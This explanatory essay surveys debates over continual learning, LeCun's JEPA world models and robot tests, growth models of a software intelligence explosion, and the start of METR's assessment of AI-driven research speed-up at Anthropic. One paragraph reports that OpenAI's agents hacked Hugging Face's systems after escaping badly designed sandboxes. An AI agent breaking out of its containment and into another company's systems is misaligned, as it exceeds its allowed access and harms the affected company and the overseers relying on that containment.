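In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described spending about 100 hours building AI tools for the podcast and finding that the models did many tasks fairly well but never got better at them. Patel argued that human workers are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements.

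Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never touched the instrument. Each student plays once, makes mistakes and is sent away, and the teacher writes instructions for the next one. No instructions would be good enough for a student to play well at the first attempt. Patel accepted that written summaries might work in programming, where most of the relevant information is already text, but expected them to be unreliable elsewhere.

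Patel also thought that solving continual learning could lead quickly to superintelligence, because copies of one model could learn different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned. If he is right, continual learning would be both a missing step towards AGI and one of the main routes beyond it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. Language models learn from what people have written, but Sutton thinks an intelligent agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him as saying that "all learning is continual". Sutton and Javed argue that because the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that needs constant updating, however much it was trained in advance.

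Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, though there is no way to measure this. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. The version published in 2024 regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units, which kept networks able to learn new things after long training. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, the loss of old knowledge, so the published results don't yet justify his claim. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

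If they are right, continual learning will require a paradigm shift, but if adapters or better notes are enough, it will require only an extension of current methods. That extension might still be a breakthrough.

### The case that notes and retraining will suffice

Human institutions also rely on writing. Each physicist knows only part of physics and eventually dies, but the field keeps its knowledge in papers, data and software. A model that can read all of a company's records in an hour may not need a year to absorb them. Developers also release new versions every few months, and each one can include corrections from many users.

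Patel's saxophone students are a poor comparison in one respect, because they are beginners. A language model doing a company's accounts starts with general accounting knowledge and only has to learn how that company differs. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to its weights, and did much better when its software preserved more of its earlier reasoning. For tasks that take hours, better use of the context window can evidently achieve much of what people had expected to require new learning methods.

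On the other hand, physicists train for years before they can use the field's papers, and that training changes their brains as well as their notes. Retraining a model every few months also doesn't teach it one company's habits unless the company agrees to share its data. The argument for relying on notes is strongest where most of the knowledge is already written down.

AI research is such a field, since its results are mostly code, measurements and papers. AI might therefore automate much of this research without continual learning, then help invent continual learning. In that case, the lack of continual learning would delay superintelligence only until AI became good enough at research.

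Research also requires a sense of which questions are worth asking, and Hassabis told IISc that people develop this only by doing research. The proofs of 2026 fit both views. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by sharing their findings as text, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on guidance from Levent Alpöge, who could build on what he had learned over months of work.

### Observations that would settle the dispute

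A direct test would compare a human newcomer with three copies of the same model in one job over six months: one copy with its memory erased every day, one that keeps notes, and one that also updates its weights. If the copy with notes kept improving as long as the newcomer did, Patel's argument would fail. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the newcomer and the copy with updated weights kept improving, he would be right about that job. Asawa and colleagues did not test weight updates, and Kongsilp tested them only in small models.

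Success in programming would prove little, since Patel already expected notes to work better there. Managing a sales team or running a kitchen would be a better test, because the people who do these jobs well often can't explain how they do them.

Evidence may also come from the economy. If companies handed whole jobs to models with fixed weights, even jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge, that would show that replacing workers doesn't require continual learning. If each new model did better on tests but companies still employed people to give the models the same context every morning, Patel's explanation would be much more convincing.

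For research, the best evidence would be a project lasting a year or more. A model with fixed weights would have to choose its own questions, drop those that weren't working and make better choices in the twelfth month than in the first, without a person like Alpöge to remember what had failed.

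## World models: the case for replacing language models

Notes and adapters would leave language models at the centre of AI. Yann LeCun thinks no such addition will produce human-level AI and that a different design has to replace language models. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

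According to Kahn, LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that language models have succeeded "because language is easy". He said they can pass the bar exam and write code, but nobody has a robot that does the housework or a car that can drive itself in all conditions. He argued that an agent needs a world model because it can plan only if it can predict what its actions will do. He thinks that current systems cannot build one and that learning one requires real-world data, such as video.

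LeCun also claims that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In earlier talks, he estimated that a four-year-old has received 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes (about 16,000 waking hours at two million bytes per second), while a language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each gets 0.9 × 10¹⁴. But one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so a byte of it usually adds much less information than a byte of text, and people who are blind from birth grow up intelligent without any visual data.

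### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument, from talks he gave in 2023, is that language models can't stay reliable over long answers. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that each step has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, that errors are independent, and that the model can never get back on course. The chance of a flawless answer of *n* steps is then:

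P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, a 100-step answer has a 37% chance of being flawless, and a 1,000-step answer has almost no chance. The table compares this with two kinds of self-correction. In the first, the model immediately repairs 90% of its errors but never finds the rest. In the second, it keeps checking, and each later step has a 20% chance of correcting a flawed answer.

| Steps | No correction | 90% repaired at once | Continued checking |
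|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 95% |

Correcting errors immediately only postpones the problem, because the chance of success falls back to 37% when the task is ten times as long. If the model keeps checking its work, the length of the answer hardly matters, but only if it can find its errors, however late.

Dependence between errors also helps. Suppose a model handles nine problems out of ten well, making errors on 0.1% of steps, but makes errors on 9.1% of steps in the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it now gets 81% of 100-step answers completely right, because most of the errors are concentrated in the same few answers.

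Measurements partly support LeCun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported in 2025 that leading models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, with a 50% success rate. The task length they could complete at that rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that success fell with task length roughly as it would if a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task. That chance is 1.1% for a model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks. LeCun's formula therefore described these agents quite well, but his conclusion didn't follow, because the error rate kept falling.

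The proofs of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the argument. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, the proof would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being valid. It is valid because Lean rejects wrong steps, which let Claude and Levent Alpöge find and replace them. Compounding errors remain a serious problem for tasks where nothing reveals mistakes.

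### How JEPA works

In 2022 LeCun proposed an alternative called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts an abstract representation of a scene, which can leave out details such as the position of every blade of grass in a field. A model that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel has to get those details right, which is impossible and rarely useful.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built the best-known example at Meta, with LeCun among them. It works as follows:

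1. **Encode.** A neural network called the encoder turns each image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells, with 1,408 numbers describing each cell.
2. **Learn from video.** Training hides parts of a video, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the encoder's representation of the hidden parts. The encoder could make this trivially easy by giving every image the same representation. To prevent that, the correct answers come from a separate copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.
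3. **Add actions.** The researchers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on recordings of a robot arm. From the current representation, the arm's position and a proposed movement, it predicts the next representation.
4. **Plan.** A person supplies a picture of the desired result, which the encoder also converts. The system tries 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each and measures how far it is from the goal. It then tries new movements similar to the best ones, and repeats this ten times.
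5. **Act and look again.** The robot makes the first movement of the best plan, takes a new picture and returns to step 4.

Suppose a scene is described by only two numbers, the positions of a gripper and a cup along a table. Both are at 5, and the goal is for both to be at 9. The predictor might predict that moving to 9 with the gripper open would leave the cup at 5, missing the goal by 4. If it predicts that moving with the gripper closed would bring the cup to 9 too, that plan meets the goal, so the robot closes the gripper.

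V-JEPA 2's representation of an image is larger than the image, though people often call such representations compressed. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and its representation contains 360,448. The model saves work by leaving out detail that nobody could predict.

### Robot tests of V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations.

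| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Carry a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Carry a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

A comparison of V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, supports LeCun's preference for abstract predictions. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never managed to pick up an object and place it. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, although it evaluated ten times as many possibilities.

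But the robots had a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the system pictures of two intermediate stages and the final one, and it switched between them after a fixed number of steps. That may be why it placed cups more reliably than it grasped them. The researchers also tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has spent awake, yet it failed to grasp a box in three out of four attempts. So the amount children see can't fully explain what they can do. Children also handle objects constantly, whereas only 62 hours of V-JEPA 2's training data showed the effects of actions.

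### Successors and scaling

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, gave the robot only a picture of the final result. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The largest predictor succeeded at grasping in 67% of trials, at lifting in 50%, and at picking up an object and placing it in 27%. Its pick-and-place rate was well below V-JEPA 2's, but the task was harder without the intermediate pictures.

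Larger models did better. In simulation, as training compute increased, the models first learned to move the arm, then to move it while holding something, then to go around an obstacle, and finally to push an object to a target. On the real robot, smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

Errors also compound in JEPA, because planning several steps ahead means feeding the model its own predictions. Zholus and colleagues first trained their models on sequences of two such predictions, and some small models got around an obstacle better than larger ones. When they extended the sequences to ten during the last phase of training, prediction errors fell and larger models became reliably better. Language models can also learn to recover from their own mistakes, so compounding errors are not a clear reason to prefer JEPA.

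Zholus and colleagues could predict the error of their two largest models from the results of smaller ones, much as developers do with language models. They also found that their models were close to the lowest error possible with the existing data and training method. Their largest training run used about 10²³ operations, not counting the encoder's earlier training. Meta used about 400 times as many for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Nobody knows what a JEPA could do if it were trained at that scale with enough robot data.

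Better design may matter more than scale. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects instead of a grid, succeeded in 86.1% of robot-arm planning tests. V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model, succeeded in 35.2%, or 58.3% with a better predictor. On four tasks with a real arm, the small model in *La-JEPA* (2026) did about as well overall as π0.5, a leading robot model with far more robot training. But π0.5 was better at the longest task, setting out two plates, a spoon and a fork.

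### GPT-6 Astra controls a robot

LeCun's claim that language models can't deal with the physical world became testable once GPT-6 Astra could write numerical commands for robots. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot team, 2026) tested it on ten simulated tasks, such as sorting objects and stacking blocks with one arm. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, while π0.5 and a model from Nvidia's Cosmos family each succeeded in 18.

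This is strong evidence that a language model can learn a good deal about space and objects. LeCun could correctly answer that Astra learned from images as well as text, but its core is still a language model, the kind of model he wants to replace. The comparison didn't include a JEPA model.

Astra did much worse at tasks that depend on touch and balance. On ten tasks with simulated hands, Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100 and π0.5 alone scored 44.2. Together they scored 61.6, with Astra correcting only about 12% of the steps. In five attempts, Astra never got a simulated walking robot to the end of an obstacle course. Each request to the model took about 40 seconds, and a real robot would have fallen over long before the next command arrived. The simulation had to pause during each request, and one 30-second run took 250 requests, or nearly three hours of pauses.

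Combining the two approaches has also helped robots. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's representations to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Success improved by 7.4% on one standard set of tasks. On a real robot, the combined system did better than the original with only a fifth of the demonstrations. This work uses JEPA to extend the current approach, whereas LeCun wants to replace it.

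### What the companies have shown

LeCun's company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The article also reports that research from his circle in May found current models brittle. In September Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and now leads AMI's work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026). AMI has worked with partners to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

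Other companies have shown more, though mostly in demonstrations. World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has a system, Marble, that creates game environments to explore, film effects and settings for robots. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates scenes that a user can move through for a few minutes. A convincing scene doesn't show that an agent could use the model to plan. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that the companies are keeping quiet to avoid helping competitors, and adds that even some suppliers don't know what the companies are building.

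Some researchers who worked on language models share LeCun's doubts. The computer scientist Louis Castricato was in the eighth year of studying them when the work began to feel like a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

### Do language models already contain world models?

A network that only predicts the next token might still learn a world model if that improves its predictions. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. They trained a small transformer on millions of games written as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It almost always predicted legal moves.

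The researchers then trained a second network to work out the board from the transformer's internal activity, and it got only 1.7% of squares wrong. When they changed the activity that represented a particular disc, the transformer began to choose moves that would be legal on the altered board. It had therefore built a model of the board and was using it to choose moves. In 2023 Neel Nanda found that the board was even easier to read if each disc was labelled "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

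Good predictions don't always come from a good model of the world, though. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law of gravity. Under that law, force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The transformer's predicted forces instead fitted a meaningless formula that changed with each sample of solar systems. Leading language models failed a similar test, even though Newton's law is in their training data.

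*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), by Ziming Liu and colleagues, traces the failure to the design of the experiment. Vafa's team had divided space into separate tokens and let the transformer see a long stretch of each orbit, so it could succeed by fitting a curve. Liu and colleagues used continuous positions and showed the model only the recent past. If a model sees just two positions, it needs something like this formula to find the next one:

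next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The only missing quantity is acceleration, which is force divided by mass. Transformers trained with a short enough history developed an internal representation of the force. But the researchers already knew that anything before the last few moments was irrelevant. In a field without a known law, nobody could be sure which information to remove.

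Transformers can therefore learn world models, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that they have. Likewise, if a JEPA model predicts representations with little error, that doesn't show it has learned why objects move as they do, so JEPA models should have to pass tests like Vafa's too.

### What would vindicate each side

The AI proofs of 2026 count against LeCun's broader claim that agents can't plan without the kind of world model he proposes, since OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for days. The proofs don't refute his view of the physical world, because he could say that mathematics, like language, consists of symbols with clear rules.

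In July, after the first of these proofs, LeCun still said that language models were useful but would not lead to real intelligence. On 1 October, weeks after the Navier–Stokes result, Fortune published an interview in which he discussed the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. Even if he is right about the cause, an agent has to anticipate the effects of its actions to break into another company's systems.

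Housework would be a good test of LeCun's position. Researchers could give a JEPA system and a language model the same amount of robot data, then have each clear the table and load the dishwasher in 100 unfamiliar kitchens in real time. He would have a strong case if JEPA did the job reliably and language models kept failing even as they got larger. A language model that succeeded at normal speed would mostly refute his claim that they can't handle the real world. One that failed could still be AGI, because the definition covers only intellectual tasks.

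The best system might also use a language model to decide what to do and a JEPA to work out how to move. In that case, LeCun would be right that language models needed a separate world model, but wrong that they had to be replaced.

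## The growth model behind a fast step from AGI to superintelligence

Whichever design reaches AGI first, superintelligence might follow within a year or take several decades. Researchers have turned I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into a growth model in which each improvement can be harder than the last. The model's outcome depends largely on a number called *r*.

### How the loop works

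Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study how AI might develop, set out the model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts when AI can do all the work of the people who improve AI software. The supply of chips stays fixed, so further progress has to come from software alone:

1. Software efficiency determines how many AI researchers can run. If a data centre runs 10,000 of them, doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run 20,000.
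2. The AI researchers make the software more efficient, so even more of them can run.
3. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before.

The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort includes all the work so far, so a field that has used a million researcher-years needs another million to double it.

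Suppose *r* is 2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 1.41 times as much work as the last, because two such increases multiply the total effort by two. But there are now twice as many researchers, so the work takes only 0.71 times as long. If *r* is ½, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers need twice as long to do it. The general rule is:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

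When *r* is 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the pace stays constant. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | r = 2 | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2× | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 4× | 8.5 | 10.7 | 12 | 14.3 |
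| 3rd | 8× | 6.0 | 9.5 | 12 | 17.0 |
| 4th | 16× | 4.2 | 8.5 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 5th | 32× | 3.0 | 7.6 | 12 | 24.0 |
| 10th | 1,024× | 0.5 | 4.2 | 12 | 57.1 |
| **All ten** | | **40** | **75** | **120** | **295** |

With *r* at 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Real software can't improve infinitely, so the model must stop applying before then. With *r* at 0.8, progress slows but never stops, and efficiency still rises a thousandfold in about 25 years.

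### Moore's law and Thorstad's objection

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. Chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found that research had also become harder in farming and medicine.

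The philosopher David Thorstad used this evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that a long period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim and needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. Ideas get harder to find, and a single slow step can hold up a whole process. Ability also tends to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while chess ratings have risen roughly linearly.

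Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini replied in 2025 that diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, because better AI also adds to the research effort. The Moore's law figures support this. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so *r* was roughly 5. Chip progress still didn't accelerate, because better chips didn't automatically supply more chip researchers. If the number of researchers had doubled with every doubling of transistors, each doubling would have taken little more than half as long as the one before.

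An *r* of 5 for chips is weak evidence about *r* for AI software, though, and Thorstad's point about ability is harder to answer. The loop can run even if no AI becomes more intelligent, since it only requires software that runs the same AI researchers on less compute. But a thousand times as many researchers may not be able to do a thousand times as much.

### Estimates of r for AI software

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both. One estimate is that pretraining efficiency triples each year, so reaching a given level of performance takes a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. Estimates of the yearly gain across the whole development process range from 3.5 to ten times,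 while one for small-scale pretraining is 1.5 times.

Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Combining these figures shows how much *r* depends on the choice of data:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort grows 2.5-fold | r if effort grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3× | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3.5× | 1.4 | 1.05 |
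| 10× | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Published estimates also fall on both sides of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill stress that the uncertainty is very large and that values below 1 are plausible. Davidson and the economist Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2.

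Better data would help, but Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent records of software research are rare. Companies rarely publish how many people worked on an improvement or how much computing power they used to test it. Past values of *r* may also be a poor guide to future ones, because *r* could fall once researchers have made the large gains.

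### Can researchers replace computing power?

In the simple model, research depends only on researchers, and the supply of chips is fixed. In practice, AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

Suppose a company can run ten large experiments a month and suddenly has 100 times as many researchers. They could choose the large experiments more carefully, learn more from small ones and find mistakes before a long run begins. To the extent that this extra thought can replace experiments, researchers and computing power are substitutes. But if every idea needs its own large experiment, most of the new researchers would have nothing to do. Researchers and computing power are then complements, like taxi drivers and taxis.

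Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. This table shows how total research effort grows when only the number of researchers increases, assuming that both inputs start out equally important:

| Researchers | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
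| 4× | 2.25× | 2× | 1.6× |
| 100× | 30× | 10× | 1.98× |
| 10,000× | 2,550× | 100× | just under 2× |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires *r* to exceed 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1 and both inputs are equally important, *r* has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. An explosion would then be possible only if improvements made later improvements so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

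The estimate of σ comes from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, companies buy more computing power per employee. If they buy four times as much per employee when relative wages double, σ is 2.

Their first estimate, using the total amount of computing power, was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. For the second, they assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as a leading model's training run, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the growth model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

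The answers differ because computing power became much cheaper while leading models grew much larger. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a leading model needs 1,000 times as much of it, one full-size experiment costs 100 times more. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. Measured by the price of computing power, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as buyers do with a good substitute. Measured by the price of a full-size experiment, they were spending a larger share on something whose price had risen faster than wages, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

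Neither estimate is strong evidence, since Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations. They also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixed the number of possible full-size experiments in advance, which is a particular problem for the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A different constant ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

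The most important question is whether small experiments remain informative as the largest models grow. If researchers can test an idea at a thousandth of full size, the computing power for one large run is enough for 1,000 tests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the limited data would rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they have to.

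### Training time and teamwork

Many improvements take effect only when developers train a new model, which can take months. With *r* at 2, the fifth doubling in the first table takes three months and the tenth about two weeks. If every doubling required a three-month training run, progress would stop accelerating at the fifth. Developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training, but they couldn't also use those gains to make the model more capable.

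Chips cannot do all the calculations in a training run at once, because some depend on the results of others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that research as a whole has the same problem. No number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before building on it. A second team also adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first.

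The standard growth models already allow for extra researchers partly repeating each other's work, which makes progress accelerate more gently but leaves the threshold for *r* at 1. Trammell objects that even these models assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. He proposes that there is a limit to how much research effort can be useful at any given time, and that better ways of dividing and coordinating the work can raise that limit. OpenAI's system for sharing insights among its Navier–Stokes agents is one example of such coordination.

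If such methods improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the simple model still holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or automation may raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising. In Trammell's model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion from software alone, but an *r* above 1 does not guarantee one.

AI agents doing research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, because every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same experimental records. But identical copies tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents one problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring when additional agents stop helping. This would test directly how many agents can usefully work on a problem, which historical data on human researchers cannot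 do.

### Tasks left to people

The model also assumes that AI can do every research task. If people still do 10% of the work on a project and AI does the other 90% instantly, the project takes a tenth as long, and adding more AI researchers can't make it any faster. If people do only 1%, the limit rises to a hundredfold speed-up.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. Efficiency gains allow more AI research with the same computing power, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. A million copies of an AI that cannot judge which research questions are worth asking could still have to wait for a person to decide. However, if each generation of AI takes over enough of the remaining human tasks, this bottleneck can keep easing.

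The software itself can also run out of room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which AI can make at most twice as fast. And if two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, perfecting one of them can at most halve the total. Progress may therefore come in "growth spurts", when AI quickly improves the parts that are easy to measure and then stalls on the rest.

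### Chips, revenue and other loops

Holding hardware fixed also leaves out ways AI could speed up its own progress. AI can help design better chips, which can run more AI. It can also earn money, which its owners can spend on more chips and data.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several such loops in one model. Research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together. For example, if the threshold is 1, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but adding economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1.

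Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other industries. Growth becomes infinite within six years. This "singularity" means that the acceleration in the model doesn't fade. It isn't a prediction of what the world would look like in year six. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

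The wider loops make acceleration more likely but a very fast step from AGI to ASI less certain, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. An explosion that depended on them could transform the economy without producing ASI in the first few months after AGI.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the current feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by merging many benchmarks into one score. According to their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared.

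At 9% per point, doubling research productivity takes about eight points, compared with five at 15%. The feedback is therefore substantial but apparently too weak to sustain acceleration without more people and computing power, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger. The estimate depends on the same uncertain data as *r*. It also assumes that faster engineering means faster research, but an engineer who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

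In a July note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which is about as much as the available evidence supports.

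A small group did much of this research. Davidson helped write the original model, the reply to Thorstad and the model with several industries, while Whitfill worked on the estimates of *r*, the study of computing power and the calibration. Agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

### A speed-up, an explosion and a high end point

Software progress can speed up briefly even if *r* doesn't exceed 1. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every 12 months, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. The next doubling takes 1.2 months. If *r* is ½, the three after that take 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months. The four doublings therefore take 18 months instead of four years, but the fifth takes more than a year. If *r* is 0.8, progress slows much more gradually, and efficiency doubles 13 times in four and a half years, an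 8,000-fold gain, before the pace returns to about one doubling a year.

A sustained explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, so *r* has to stay above 1 without some other limit taking over. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace, which includes growth in computing power as well as better software.

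The speed of progress does not determine how far it goes. An explosion that reached the limits of software after four doublings would increase efficiency only 16-fold. Slower progress with more room to improve could eventually go much further.

Davidson and Houlden also describe a much higher end point. They start from 30,000 AI systems that are as capable as top human experts and think 30 times as fast as a person. These could become 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking at 120 times human speed. Multiplying the number of systems by their speed gives a 4,000-fold increase in the amount of thinking, before counting any gain in quality. Each new researcher would exceed the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. Davidson and Houlden don't put much faith in these specific numbers.

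Such a population might still not be an ASI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI research needs from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and the loop can continue if only the narrow ones improve. AI might become extremely good at writing training code, where tests quickly show whether a change worked, while progressing much more slowly in medicine. Superintelligence would require the gains to spread to fields where experiments are slow, data are scarce and results can't be scored within an hour.

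## Anthropic in 2026: a measured speed-up of AI research by AI

Growth models can't establish whether AI has already begun to speed up its own development. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In 2026, it let outside researchers study its internal data for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. But before they published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that they had found most informative.

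### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with staff and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

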